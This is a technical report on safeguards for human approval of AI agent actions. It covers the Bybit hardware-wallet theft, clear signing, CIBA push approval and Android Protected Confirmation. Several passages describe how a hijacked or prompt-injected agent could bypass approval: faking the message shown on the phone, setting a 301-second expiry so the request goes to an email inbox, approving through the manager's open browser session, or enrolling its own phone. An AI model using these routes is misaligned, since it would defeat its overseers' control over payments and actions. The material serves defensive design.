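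Alex Seigler demonstrated this at the hackathon. According to Yubico, the backup key could recover accounts created after it had been locked away. But an attacker who replaced the backup key's seed with their own would be enrolled as the backup for every later account. The company would have to protect that seed as carefully as the list of approvers.

To cancel a lost YubiKey, the company also needs a record of where it registered each derived key, because outside services can't see which keys came from the same YubiKey. Someone who finds the YubiKey should not be able to approve anything if the signing key requires a PIN or fingerprint. If the company created the signing key with a touch-only policy, someone who has the YubiKey and can reach the approval program could sign.

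### Agents on remote servers

An agent in a data centre has nobody beside it to touch a YubiKey. Plugging the YubiKey into the server and allowing it to sign unattended would protect the private key from theft, but an agent that controls the server could then request signatures at any time. The approver therefore has to keep the YubiKey and receive signing requests remotely.

HYPR, another identity company, sells a product that follows this pattern with ordinary passkeys. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes a gateway that keeps the credentials for a company's tools and gives agents only short-lived tokens for particular tools. The gateway asks the agent's human supervisor to approve sensitive operations with a passkey. The product can also route coding agents on employees' computers through the gateway. On macOS it can block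 their traffic, but on Windows 11 it mainly reports what they do.

previewSign would fit the same arrangement, since the gateway can derive public keys and verify signatures without a YubiKey attached. It does nothing to shorten the wait, however. An agent that reaches a payment at 3 a.m. has to stop until the manager picks up the key, and the approval may expire before then. One touch per signature also becomes tiring if the company asks for too many. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST warned of such "consent exhaustion" at an industry conference, as Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports. The temptation is then to let one touch cover a whole night's payments, as the hackathon's fleet of agents did.

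## The 2025 Bybit theft, approved on hardware wallets

Unlike a YubiKey, a hardware wallet has a screen, but the screen helps only if people can understand what it shows. On 21 February 2025, three signers at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, used hardware wallets to approve what they thought was a routine transfer. The transaction instead gave thieves control of the company's main store of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain.

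The thieves took 401,347 ether. Crystal Intelligence, a blockchain analysis company, also lists about 113,000 stolen tokens backed by ether. Estimates of the total range from $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion, the figure in the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). It was the largest known cryptocurrency theft until October 2026, when about $6.3 billion was stolen from Binance, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026).

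### How the signers came to approve it

Bybit kept the ether in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that can hold money and release it under fixed rules. The contract came from Safe, which makes multi-signature wallets, and it required three signatures. *The Bybit/Safe Hack* (de Lachèze-Murel and Grilhault des Fontaines, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Each signer opened Safe's website, read the transaction there, connected a Ledger hardware wallet, and approved it on the device.

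The attackers changed the website:

1. They took over a Safe developer's computer and used it to alter the code of Safe's site. An archived copy shows the alteration in place on 19 February, according to the security company Elastic. The added code became active only for Bybit, so other customers noticed nothing.
2. On 21 February, Bybit prepared to move 30,000 ether to the wallet it used for daily business, and the page showed that transfer correctly.
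3. When a signer went to approve, the altered page sent a different transaction to the hardware wallet.
4. After the device had signed, the page put the original details back, so the next signer also saw a normal request.
5. With three signatures collected, the attackers submitted the transaction themselves. It replaced the wallet's code with theirs, and they emptied the wallet without needing any more signatures.

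| | Shown on the page | Signed on the devices |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Bybit's everyday wallet | A contract the attackers had written |
| Amount | 30,000 ether | 0 |
| Operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a "delegate call" |
| Data | None | A call to a function named "transfer" |

A delegate call runs another contract's code with full access to the wallet's stored settings, including the one that determines which code controls the wallet. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* points out that the function's name disguised the data as a simple transfer, whereas a function called "upgrade" might have made the signers suspicious.

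### Valid signatures on the wrong transaction

The cryptography worked, and the private keys never left the devices. The contract correctly verified three signatures on the exact transaction it then carried out. DL News reported that Sygnia, a firm that investigated the theft, found no flaw in Safe's contracts and no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems. An action digest could not have prevented the theft, because the attackers changed the transaction before anyone signed it.

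What the devices displayed is less certain. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, compared the genuine and altered requests on similar wallets to reconstruct what the devices could have shown. Safe's transactions use EIP-712, an Ethereum format for signing structured messages. A device that supports the format can list the destination, amount, operation and data. Without that support, the user has to approve data they cannot interpret, which is called blind signing.

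Even the list of fields is hard to read, because it contains long hexadecimal addresses and a digit for the operation, with no statement that the transaction will replace the wallet's code. Bybit had also made a legitimate delegate call in January to move a different token, so a signer who noticed the "1" that marks such a call might have remembered that harmless transaction. De Lachèze-Murel and Grilhault des Fontaines blame the Ledger's small screen and the long strings of characters, although they write for a company that sells an alternative to such devices.

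The signers also didn't check carefully. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, said he had not verified the data on his Ledger, according to CertiK. *Case study Bybit hack*, by the smart contract auditor Cyfrin, calls this admission the "linchpin" of the theft. That is fair if his device listed the transaction's fields, because someone expecting to send 30,000 ether could have stopped on seeing an amount of zero. If it showed only a hash, he could not have spotted the problem without something to compare it with.

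### Three signers and one web page

Requiring three signatures protects against one dishonest signer or one stolen device, but much less against a false display that all the signers read. Safe's page showed a genuine transfer, so nobody could have spotted the fraud on that page, and adding more signers would not have helped.

Signers could have protected themselves independently by checking the device or by obtaining the transaction through different software. A simple automatic check might also have exposed the attack after the first approval. Rivas and colleagues conclude that Safe's server stored the original transfer together with a signature made for the altered one. Comparing the two would have revealed the mismatch. They report that Safe has since added this check.

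Checking a transaction with a second tool is not enough if that tool runs on the same compromised machine. Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending service, lost about $50 million in October 2024 after attackers planted malware on its developers' computers. Four Pillars, a research company, says the developers had checked the transactions in Safe's interface and in a simulator, which predicts a transaction's effects. The transactions looked normal in both, but the developers' Ledger hardware wallets received a request to hand control of Radiant's contracts to the attacker.

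In the same way, one altered web page could deceive two managers approving the 4,800-euro invoice, unless one of them reads the payment details in a phone app that gets them directly from the gateway.

### Recalculating the hash on a second machine

Signers can check an unreadable transaction by calculating its hash again elsewhere. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends a verification script on a separate, secure computer:

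1. The signer gives the script the details of the intended transaction.
2. The script lists those details and calculates the hash that the hardware wallet ought to show.
3. The signer compares this with the hash on the device, byte by byte, and refuses to sign if they differ.

In Bybit's case, the script would have calculated the hash of a 30,000-ether transfer, and the Ledger would have shown a different hash. The method needs no new hardware and works for any transaction, however complicated.

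The signer still has to read the details on the second machine. If the attackers had shown their transaction openly on Safe's page and the signer had copied it into the script, the hashes would have matched. The signer should therefore get the expected destination and amount from a source other than Safe's page, such as the company's own transfer order.

The comparison is also tedious. A 32-byte hash has 64 hexadecimal characters, and people are tempted to check only the first and last four. Those eight characters have about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough that an attacker's computer can vary an unimportant field of a harmful transaction until its hash matches them. Comparing all 64 characters is reasonable for a transfer of 30,000 ether that happens every few weeks, but hardly for an agent that asks for approval 20 times a day.

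### Clear signing

Clear signing means that the device itself shows the transaction in words. This is difficult because a transaction contains only what the blockchain needs to execute it. It might contain the number 4800000000 with no label to show whether that is an amount, a date or a percentage.

*ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines a file format that supplies the missing information. Each file, called a descriptor, has three main parts. The context section identifies the contracts the file applies to, the metadata section contains names and other constants, and the display section specifies how to show each function and its parameters.

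Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* gives the example of Tether (USDT), a token meant to be worth one dollar. If someone pays a supplier 4,800 USDT, the device would combine the transaction and the descriptor like this:

| In the transaction | Supplied by the descriptor | On the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Function `transfer` | This function means "Send" | Send |
| `_value`: 4800000000 | An amount of USDT, with six decimal places | Amount: 4,800 USDT |
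| `_to`: a 20-byte address | The recipient, shown by a trusted name if there is one | To: the supplier's name or address |

The descriptor does not change the transaction, and it applies only to the contract addresses listed in its context. The address restriction is important because anybody can write a contract with a function named "transfer", as Bybit's attackers did. A wallet that only decoded the function name would have displayed the attackers' call as a transfer, but Tether's descriptor would not have applied to their contract.

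Four Pillars argues that clear signing could have stopped the Bybit theft if the signers' devices had shown that the transaction would replace the wallet's code and the signers had read the screens. This is somewhat optimistic, because the code that made the replacement was in the attackers' own contract, and they had no reason to publish an honest description of it. A descriptor for Safe's wallet could have labelled the delegate call, but ERC-7730 lets a device show only a hash for the unknown contract inside it.

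The format does require wallets to warn clearly about outside information they cannot verify. A warning about an unknown contract during a routine transfer would have been a good reason to stop, but such warnings would be less effective for signers who saw them every week.

### Who vouches for the description

A false descriptor would again mislead the signer, this time on a more trustworthy screen. Castillo and colleagues expect application developers to write the descriptors, since they know best what their contracts do. But a dishonest developer could write "Claim reward" as the description of a function that takes all of a user's tokens.

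Descriptors submitted to the public registry go through automated checks and a review by maintainers, according to Ledger, but Sourcify stresses that listing a descriptor does not mean approving it. A companion proposal, ERC-8176, lets auditors and wallet makers sign statements that a descriptor accurately represents its contract. These statements are also called attestations, though they concern a text's accuracy, not a device's origin. Each wallet chooses whose statements to accept, and Clear Signing's *Governance* rules out a central authority that would decide for all wallets.

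This arrangement avoids a single point of failure, but two wallets may show the same transaction differently. It also relies on auditors to issue attestations. Cyfrin published the first round, but Four Pillars notes that auditors get no dedicated reward for this and doubts that volunteers can keep up.

A wallet can refuse to use a descriptor whose attestation has been revoked and treat the contract as having no description. A participant in *EIP-7730*, the standard's public discussion, argued that this is not always enough and proposed a separate status for descriptors removed as malicious. Without that status, a user who sees only that a description is missing might go ahead with blind signing.

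An accurate descriptor can still produce misleading text if an attacker controls one of the inserted values. Castillo and colleagues give the example of a token whose name contains the words "to vitalik.eth", which would make the sentence on the screen appear to name a trusted recipient before the real address. They recommend also showing each value separately, or making the details easy to open.

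### Adoption by late 2026

*Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) cites the Bybit theft as one of the losses that blind signing contributed to. Ledger developed clear signing and proposed ERC-7730 in February 2024. On 12 May 2026, the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the blockchain's development, took over Ledger's registry and launched the format as an open standard. A neutral host makes it easier for Ledger's competitors to take part, since they would otherwise have depended on a registry run by Ledger.

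At the launch, descriptors covered only a small fraction of the contracts in active use. Four Pillars counted 346 descriptors on 7 May, from 44 blockchain applications including Safe and Tether. By late November, Ledger and Trezor had working implementations, but ERC-7730 was still a draft. According to that draft, hardware wallets would at first have only limited support for calls nested inside other calls, the structure the Bybit attackers used.

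Users with a supported device may still face blind signing. Ledger's *Clear Signing overview* explains that a transaction from another company's wallet software appears in readable form only if that company has an agreement with Ledger. A company that relies on clear signing should therefore tell its signers to reject any transaction the device can't show in readable form, because malware on the laptop might otherwise force blind signing by withholding the descriptor the device needs to display it.

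Descriptors are too large to store on the device, so Ledger's software looks them up on the company's servers. The Protos article *Ledger's SDK snitched users' transaction data and device info* reported in November 2026 that, by default, the software was sending Ledger the device model and the addresses users dealt with. Ledger's security team replied that the lookup needs transaction details and that the company keeps none of the data. The laptop can safely pass the descriptor to the device only if the device can detect tampering, and ERC-7730 requires a cryptographic check for this.

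The device also has to be genuine. In October 2026, Trezor warned customers of one reseller about a suspected implant between a wallet's main board and its screen, according to The Block's *Trezor reports suspected hardware implant in Safe 5 sold by CryptoBilis* (2026). The implant could reportedly read the recovery phrase, which a thief can use to recreate the private keys. Ledger confirmed tampering in devices from the same reseller, and analysts estimated related losses at more than $86 million. A company should buy approval devices from the manufacturer or a reseller it has checked.

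### From contract calls to tool calls

No AI agent took part in the Bybit theft, but an agent's tool call can be just as hard to read. A request to a payment service may identify the supplier by an internal number and give the amount in cents. A gateway could use a descriptor to turn this into "Pay 4,800 euros to Example Supplies", followed by the account number. The descriptor would have to come from the company or a reviewer it trusts. If the agent can edit the descriptor, or look up the supplier's name in a list it controls, a prompt injection can falsify the text without tampering with the approver's screen.

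The comparison is weaker when the code behind a tool can change. An auditor can compare a descriptor with a smart contract's public code, and most contracts stay the same or change visibly. The operator of an online service can change what a request does without changing its name or parameters, so a carefully reviewed description may suddenly become false.

Shell commands fit the model worst because, unlike a contract, they have no limited list of functions. Sourcify guesses that ERC-7730 can describe perhaps 99% of cases for contracts, but Weng's program could not interpret most ordinary shell commands.

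Restricting what people can approve may therefore help more than describing it better. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler contract that allowed only transfers. Trail of Bits recommends disabling delegate calls, limiting where funds can go, and delaying large transfers so someone has time to react. Banks have a similar advantage when their devices need to show only an amount and a payee. A company can give its invoice agent a payment tool with four fields instead of a shell and the bank password, so that the manager's approval request is short enough to read on a small screen.

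## Push approval on a separate phone

A phone can show an agent's request on its own screen and return the user's answer without going through the agent's computer. Auth0, the identity company that worked with IBM and Yubico, sells such a service for AI agents. It uses Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard that lets a program request a user's approval on another device.

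*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) gives examples such as a bank teller identifying a customer and a shopper approving a purchase at a payment terminal. In both, someone else controls the device that makes the request. The same is true of an agent that runs on a server while its user is away. Some web pages cite the wrong standard for CIBA. WorkOS, another identity company, calls it "RFC 9126", which is the number for Pushed Authorization Requests, a way to send the details of a login request directly to the server instead of through the browser.

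### The 4,800-euro payment, step by step

Suppose the invoice agent runs on a company server. Its backend, the program that makes the agent's tool calls, wants to use a payment service. The payment service is the enforcement point, and it accepts only access tokens, which are temporary credentials, from Auth0's authorisation server. Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA* describes the following procedure for a money transfer:

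1. The backend looks up the finance manager's user ID. It sends Auth0 this ID, its own credentials, the permission it wants and a short text called the binding message.
2. Auth0 replies immediately with a request number and an expiry time, by default 300 seconds.
3. Auth0 sends a notification to the manager's enrolled phone. Auth0's Guardian app, or the company's own app, fetches the request from Auth0 and displays it.
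4. The manager accepts or declines, and the app sends the answer to Auth0.
5. The backend asks Auth0 about every five seconds whether the manager has decided. After an approval, it receives an access token.
6. The backend sends the payment and the token to the payment service, which checks the token and pays.

CIBA calls the repeated checks in step 5 poll mode. In ping mode, the authorisation server sends a notification to a web address that the backend registered earlier, and the backend then collects the token. In push mode, which is unrelated to push notifications on the phone, the server sends the token straight to that address. The mode affects how quickly the backend learns of the decision, but the manager sees the same request in all three.

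The request number contains at least 128 bits of randomness, so nobody can guess it. Only the program that made the request can exchange the number for a token, and only once. Auth0 also ignores permissions the manager gave earlier and asks again for every CIBA request.

### Who writes the message on the phone

The phone is independent of the agent's machine, but the requesting side supplies the binding message. Fernandez and colleagues intended it as a visual cue, such as the code "W4SCT", that would appear on both a payment terminal and a phone so the shopper could tell that the two requests belonged together. Agent developers use the same field to describe the action, and a background agent may have no screen for the manager to compare with the phone.

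The field is also small. Auth0 allows 64 characters, and "Pay 4800.00 EUR to Example Supplies DE89370400440532013000" takes up 58, which leaves too little room for the invoice number. Ping Identity allows eight, which fits only the invoice number, "INV-2071". In *CIBA Binding Messages*, a ticket about adding guidance on the field, the person who raised it was unsure what to recommend and put it on hold.

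How much a hijacked agent can falsify the message depends on which code writes it. In the shopping agent from Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization*, ordinary code inserts the quantity and product from the tool call into a preset sentence. The model chooses the text of the product name but can't add its own explanation. The tool also accepts a price limit, which the sentence omits, so the user approves a purchase without seeing what it may cost. An attacker who controls the backend could replace the whole sentence.

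*Out-of-Band, Just-in-time Auth for MCP* (Dissanayaka, 2026) suggests signing binding messages to prevent tampering. A signature would show that nobody changed the message after the backend wrote it, but a hijacked backend could sign a false one. Having the company's gateway make the CIBA request is safer. The gateway receives the tool call, writes the message from the call's parameters and keeps the resulting token away from the agent.

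### Putting the payment into the token

An ordinary access token carries broad permissions called scopes, such as "make payments". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a field for the details of one action. With Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), the backend would send this with the request for the invoice:

```json
{
  "type": "money_transfer",
  "instructedAmount": {"amount": "4800.00", "currency": "EUR"},
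  "destinationAccount": "DE89370400440532013000",
  "beneficiary": "Example Supplies",
  "subject": "INV-2071"
}
```

The phone can show each field under its own label. After the manager approves, Auth0 attaches the same details to the token, and the payment service compares them with the payment request it receives from the backend. If the request is for 4,801 euros or a different account, the service rejects it.

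This leaves an attacker little to gain by lying in the request. If the details contain the supplier's account, the token can't be used to pay the attacker, and if they contain the attacker's account, the phone shows it. The manager still has to notice the wrong number, and the attacker can put "Example Supplies" beside it because the requesting side also supplies the beneficiary's name. The app should therefore display the account number prominently and leave out any explanation from the agent. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, such explanations undid most of the benefit of an accurate card.

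Small mistakes in the app can remove this protection. One request may contain several sets of details, and Auth0 provides a function that returns only those of a chosen type. An app that displayed only payments would hide a second set covering permission to change the account's settings. Auth0 tells developers to show all relevant details, whatever their type. However, its sample transfer masks all but the last four digits of account numbers. If a company copied this, the manager and the payment service would have only four digits to compare.

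The payment service relies on Auth0's statement that the manager approved. It doesn't receive a signature over the payment from the manager's phone, so an attacker who controlled the authorisation server could issue a valid token without asking anyone. In a system from Proof, an identity company, a hardware-protected key signs evidence that links the user's verified identity to the approved terms, and the receiving service can check that evidence itself, according to Biometric Update. But the agent presents the action to the user, so the description is less independent of the agent.

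### What the payment service has to check

Auth0 checks only that each set of details has a type the company has registered, and makes the receiving service responsible for checking the contents. The RAR standard requires the authorisation server to also reject unknown fields, invalid values and missing information.

If the payment service checks only that the token is valid, the manager's approval of one payment permits any payment. In one of Auth0's examples, the token lasts 86,400 seconds (one day). During that time, a hijacked backend could pay the attacker with the token that the manager approved for paying the supplier.

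Auth0's shopping agent doesn't use RAR. Its token carries the scope `product:buy`, which doesn't specify a product or quantity. If a user approved the purchase of two notebooks, the agent could use the token to buy a hundred laptops instead, unless the shop made further checks.

Comparing the details doesn't stop the backend from making the same payment twice. CIBA allows each request number to be used only once, but an access token normally works until it expires. Lodderstedt and colleagues include a transaction number in their sample token so that services can trace a payment. The payment service could also use that number to reject repeats.

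The payment service also has to check who approved the payment. The backend chooses whom to ask, so an attacker who controls it could send the request to an accomplice, or to a colleague who approves every request. The token identifies the user, but the service needs its own list of people who may approve payments from the account.

Some products also tie the token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. Envoy, from the identity company Descope, does this for consumer agents, according to Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026). The agent's own backend has the key, however, so the payment service still has to compare the details.

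### Email, chat, text messages and push

CIBA leaves it to the authorisation server how to reach the user. The methods differ in what an approval proves, especially when the agent can use the manager's accounts. From weakest to strongest, they are:

| Method | What an approval shows | How someone else could give it |
|---|---|---|
| Email link | Someone could open the manager's mail and, in Auth0's version, had a login session | An agent with access to the inbox and the manager's browser opens the link |
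| Chat message | Someone controlled the manager's chat account | An agent uses a stored token or an open chat window |
| Text message | Someone received messages for the manager's number | An attacker has the number moved to another SIM card, or the laptop receives copies of the messages |
| Push to an app with its own private key | The enrolled phone answered | An attacker controls the phone or has enrolled another one |

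How the first three rank depends on what the agent can access. A text message is better than email against an agent that manages the inbox, but a criminal can receive it by persuading the phone company to transfer the number. NIST's login rules prohibit email for this kind of check and restrict text messages.

A push app can create a private key when the manager enrols the phone and use it to sign each answer. A stolen password is then not enough to approve a payment. If the app also requires a fingerprint or PIN, someone who picks up the unlocked phone can't approve a payment. The company needs attestation to prove that the app and phone are genuine, and it could add a security key for the largest payments.

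Auth0's *Email Notifications with CIBA* explains that the link in an approval email opens a browser page, which asks for the manager's password if there is no active session. An agent using a browser where the manager is already logged in might therefore be able to approve its own request. The company can require another login factor at this point. Auth0 recommends push because email is vulnerable to phishing, and a company must explicitly enable email approval.

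Enabling both push and email approval makes it possible to bypass the phone. Auth0 uses push for requests that expire within 300 seconds and email for longer ones. The backend sets the expiry time, so a hijacked backend could set it to 301 seconds and move the approval from the manager's phone to an inbox that the agent can read. A company whose agent has access to the approver's mail should leave email approval off.

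Auth0 lets administrators invite a user by email to enrol a phone for push approval. If an agent with access to the user's inbox reads the invitation first, it might be able to enrol its own device. NIST warns about this kind of unauthorized binding.

### Push fatigue and number matching

Push approval became common for logins before companies used it for agents, and attackers first exploited it in logins. In September 2022, an attacker who had probably bought an Uber contractor's password tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. According to Uber, the contractor eventually accepted one, and the attacker then reached several internal systems.

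Number matching spread after attacks of this kind. The login page shows a number, and the user has to type it into the phone app. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended the method in October 2022, and Microsoft made it compulsory for push logins in its authenticator app in May 2023. A user who receives a stranger's request can't see the stranger's login page, so doesn't know the number. But the attacker can still phone the user, pretend to be from the IT department and read the number out.

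CIBA's binding message offers weaker protection because a user can tap "approve" without comparing the codes. The two-screen method that NIST no longer accepts has the same weakness.

Number matching doesn't help when the bad request comes from the user's own agent. Suppose the manager is talking to the invoice agent, which shows the number 47 and sends a payment request to the phone. The manager types 47, which confirms that the request came from the conversation on the manager's screen. If a planted instruction in an invoice has changed the account number, the request still comes from that conversation, so 47 still matches. The manager can only catch the problem by reading the account number.

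Strangers can't send CIBA requests as easily as they can try passwords on a login page, because the authorisation server accepts requests only from registered programs. Fernandez and colleagues recommend that these programs identify themselves with public-key cryptography instead of a shared secret. Unwanted prompts are therefore more likely to come from the company's own backend, either because an attacker has taken it over or because a faulty agent keeps repeating its request after a refusal. Auth0 limits requests to five per minute for each user, but that still allows 300 an hour, so the company needs to set its own, much lower limit.

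CIBA also includes an optional user code, a secret that the user gives to the requesting program before it may send a prompt. The program must ask for the code each time and must not store it. This works at a call centre, where the customer is on the line, but a background agent would have to interrupt the manager twice, first for the code and then for approval. A hijacked agent that had received the code once could also break the rule by storing the code and reusing it.

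### When nobody answers

If the manager doesn't answer, Auth0 issues no token and the payment service doesn't pay. Denial by default is right for payments, but it means a flat phone battery can make a payment late.

Push requests expire quickly. Auth0's last at most five minutes, and Ping Identity's last two minutes by default and five at most. Dissanayaka proposes a one-minute default for agents, with longer limits where appropriate. These limits suit someone who is expecting the request, but a manager in an hour-long meeting will miss it.

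Auth0's email requests can stay open for up to 72 hours, so one sent at 5 p.m. on Friday could last until 5 p.m. on Monday. However, email is less secure than the method with the five-minute limit. A company that uses Auth0 could choose either method, or it could keep the payment pending at its gateway and send a new push request when the manager is available. The gateway would then need a record of the manager's working hours or a way for the manager to ask for pending requests.

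Auth0 returns the same error message whether a manager misses a request or refuses it. A backend that retries automatically could therefore keep asking a manager who has already refused. The safest rule is to treat both cases as a refusal until a person asks for another attempt.

The agent also has to be able to continue its task after waiting for the user's decision. Auth0's software has a mode in which the tool call blocks until the user answers, but Auth0 recommends it only for development because the waiting process may crash or time out. By default, the software interrupts the task so that the agent can resume it after the decision. Other work that doesn't depend on the payment can continue in the meantime.

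Before the task resumes, a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand or the supplier may have withdrawn it, so the gateway should check the invoice again just before it pays. Help Net Security describes a sensible arrangement in which a travel agent built with Envoy finds a flight overnight, holds the fare and sends the customer a request with the airline, times and total price. The hold keeps the terms fixed until the customer approves the request the next morning.

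The request and the token have separate expiry times. A long limit for the request gives the manager time to answer, but the token should last only a few minutes after the manager approves. Otherwise, an approval given on Monday morning could still be used on Monday night.

### Several approvers

CIBA requires each request to identify exactly one user. If the company wants two managers to approve the invoice, it has to send two requests and collect two tokens. Neither standard specifies how to combine them, so the payment service has to check that the tokens name different people and contain the same details. If the service accepted any single valid token, it would pay after the first approval.

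Both managers would also read details from the same backend, much like Bybit's three signers, who all read the same web page. The second manager adds more protection by checking the account number against the supplier's record in the accounting system.

A company may instead ask several managers and accept whichever answer arrives first. This shortens the wait but makes it easier for a bad request to succeed. If three managers each independently approved 20% of bad requests and all three answered, at least one would approve about 49% of them. A refusal should therefore cancel the request for everyone, including when the first manager is on holiday and the request goes to a deputy. The gateway should choose the deputy from a fixed list, so that a hijacked backend can't keep sending the request to new people until someone approves it.

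### CIBA and the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) did not officially support CIBA in late 2026. In August, it had two official authorisation extensions, one for programs that act without a user and one for companies that manage their employees' access centrally. In November, the charter of MCP's authorisation group included RAR among its topics but didn't mention CIBA.

Dissanayaka, an architect at the software company WSO2, proposed CIBA as an optional extension at an MCP developers' summit in Bengaluru, and presented its place in the protocol as an open question. The proposal allows only poll mode and requires a binding message. It also restricts CIBA to programs that can keep their credentials secret, which excludes many agents on users' own computers. In general use, a program would have to identify the user with a token from an earlier login, so it couldn't discover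 accounts by guessing email addresses. Programs could fall back on an ordinary browser login where CIBA isn't available.

A proposal becomes part of MCP only if it addresses a problem that the authorisation group thinks is worth solving and the protocol's maintainers then accept it.

MCP already has step-up authorisation, which Cloudflare (2026) added to one of its servers in October. When a tool call needs a permission that the user hasn't granted, the server identifies the missing permission and the agent client asks the user to approve it. This limits an agent's initial access, but Cloudflare keeps permissions once the user grants them, so approving one change may allow later changes of the same type. The request also starts in the agent client instead of on a phone.

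Developers can combine CIBA with MCP without waiting for an official extension. WSO2's *Access Control for Ambient Agents* is a tutorial for building an agent that uses both. Descope describes starting the CIBA request from a hook in the agent's program. This is easy to add, but the agent might be able to change the check.

Other parts of the system still need custom work. A company may have to build and maintain its own phone app if it doesn't want to use its identity provider's. *Discovery and Device Lifecycle for OAuth Push-Based Authentication* (Bandyopadhayaya, 2026) proposes a standard that would let one app work with any authorisation server that supports it. RAR also has no standard way for a program to find out which details a service expects, so developers have to agree on them separately. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes one, which would be particularly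 useful for agents because they may encounter a new tool while they are working. Both proposals are still drafts.

For the invoice, the company can put CIBA behind its gateway. The agent calls the gateway as an ordinary MCP server. The gateway has Auth0 contact the manager, returns a pending status to the agent, and makes the payment after checking the token. The agent client doesn't need to support CIBA, and the token never reaches the agent.

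## Android Protected Confirmation and what an attested phone can prove

A push request reaches the manager on a separate phone, but the phone's operating system still draws the text, so malware that controls the phone can change it. In 2018, Google closed this gap on some Android phones with Android Protected Confirmation, which shows a short message on a screen that Android itself can't alter and then signs the message. Few phones and apps used it, and Google has moved to retire it. Phones can still prove a good deal about their keys, apps and software, but they can't prove which words their owner read.

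### From the prompt to the signature

*Android Protected Confirmation* (Danisevskis, 2018) announced the feature for Android 9. The feature relies on the Trusted Execution Environment (TEE), a protected area of the phone's processor that runs separately from Android. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* describes two programs in the TEE: ConfirmationUI, which displays the message and collects the answer, and KeyMint, which holds the keys and signs with them.

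The app first has KeyMint create a key that can sign only confirmed messages. The phone's hardware issues a certificate that states this restriction, and the company's gateway checks the certificate and stores the public key. The 4,800-euro payment would then work like this:

1. The gateway sends the app the text of the prompt and a one-time number.
2. The app passes both to Android. The text is for display, and the number goes into a field for extra data, which the phone signs but doesn't show.
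3. ConfirmationUI takes over the whole screen and displays the text.
4. If the manager accepts, ConfirmationUI combines the text and the extra data into one message and issues a token for it.
5. The app asks KeyMint to sign the message. KeyMint refuses unless it has a valid token for exactly that message.
6. The app sends the message and signature to the gateway, which checks them and pays.

The token prevents Android from forging a confirmation. According to Android code published by e Foundation, which maintains its own version of Android, the token is a 32-byte keyed hash of the message. Computing it requires a secret that only ConfirmationUI and KeyMint share. Malware in Android can pass the message and token between the two programs, but it can't produce a token for a different message.

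Google claims this holds even if an attacker has taken over Android's kernel, the core of the operating system. The attacker could still block the prompt or keep the signature from being delivered, which would delay the payment but not falsify it.

### What the server has to check

The guarantee depends on the gateway as much as on the phone. Android Developers, Google's documentation site for app makers, lists these checks:

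- The signature is valid, and the key's certificate belongs to a chain that the server trusts.
- The certificate contains the flag `TRUSTED_CONFIRMATION_REQUIRED`. Otherwise, malware could enrol an ordinary key and sign any text with it.
- If the key is of the RSA type, it can't also encrypt or decrypt. RSA decryption uses the same calculation as signing, so it might offer a way around the confirmation.
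- The extra data belongs to an open request that the server has not processed before.
- The displayed text describes the action that the server is about to carry out.

A developer could easily get the last check wrong. If the prompt reads "Approve invoice INV-2071?" and the app puts the account number in the extra data, the signature covers both, but the manager sees only the invoice number. An attacker who changed the account number would obtain a valid signature. Android Developers therefore warns against server code that relies on the extra data matching the text.

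The gateway can avoid the problem by writing the whole payment into the prompt: "Pay 4,800.00 EUR to Example Supplies, account DE89370400440532013000, invoice INV-2071?" When the reply arrives, the gateway regenerates the prompt from the payment it is about to send and compares it with the text in the reply. Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt* recommends this comparison because interpreting the text would require a separate program for every language.

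An attacker might try to use malware on the phone to get the manager to approve a payment to the attacker's account. The malware would have to pass the attacker's details to ConfirmationUI, where the manager can see them, because signed text with the supplier's details wouldn't match the payment. As with any other display, the gateway still has to write the text from the tool call.

Accepting the prompt also doesn't show who accepted it. Android's certificates list user authentication and trusted confirmation as separate restrictions on a key, so a company that needs both should check for both. The feature doesn't keep the payment secret either. Google promises only that nobody can change the message, so other software on the phone may be able to read it.

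### Payments and insulin pumps

Royal Bank of Canada planned to use Protected Confirmation for transfers between individuals. Duo Security, Nok Nok Labs and ProxToMe planned to use it for logins. Two medical companies, Insulet and Bigfoot Biomedical, wanted to use it to control their devices.

Insulet, which makes insulin pumps worn on the skin, modified its Omnipod DASH system in a test environment so that the user confirmed the insulin dose on the phone's protected screen. A false display could be fatal, because a patient could approve two units and receive twenty. Danisevskis hoped the feature would let patients use their own phones instead of an expensive separate remote control. This was only a demonstration, and the US regulator had not cleared the system for use with the Pixel 3 or Protected Confirmation.

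### What phone makers had to build

Google's Pixel 3 and 3 XL were the first phones with Protected Confirmation. The feature was optional in Android 9, and other manufacturers that wanted to include it had to meet the conditions in the Android Open Source Project's *Protected confirmation implementation*.

The manufacturer had to ensure that the kernel could not access the screen or the input while the dialog was open. All the firmware involved had to be trustworthy, including the display panel's driver, which could otherwise hide the message. If the phone used a physical button, the button's wire had to be one that no kernel-controlled component could drive. If it used the touchscreen, the TEE had to clean up the touch controller's state before relying on it.

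Other rules dealt with deception and accidental taps:

- The dialog ignores input for at least one second, so that someone who is already tapping can't accept a prompt that suddenly appears.
- It doesn't rotate, because a compromised system could use rotation to misplace the buttons or the text.
- No notification may cover it, and an incoming call cancels it.
- Screen-sharing software may neither show it nor answer it.
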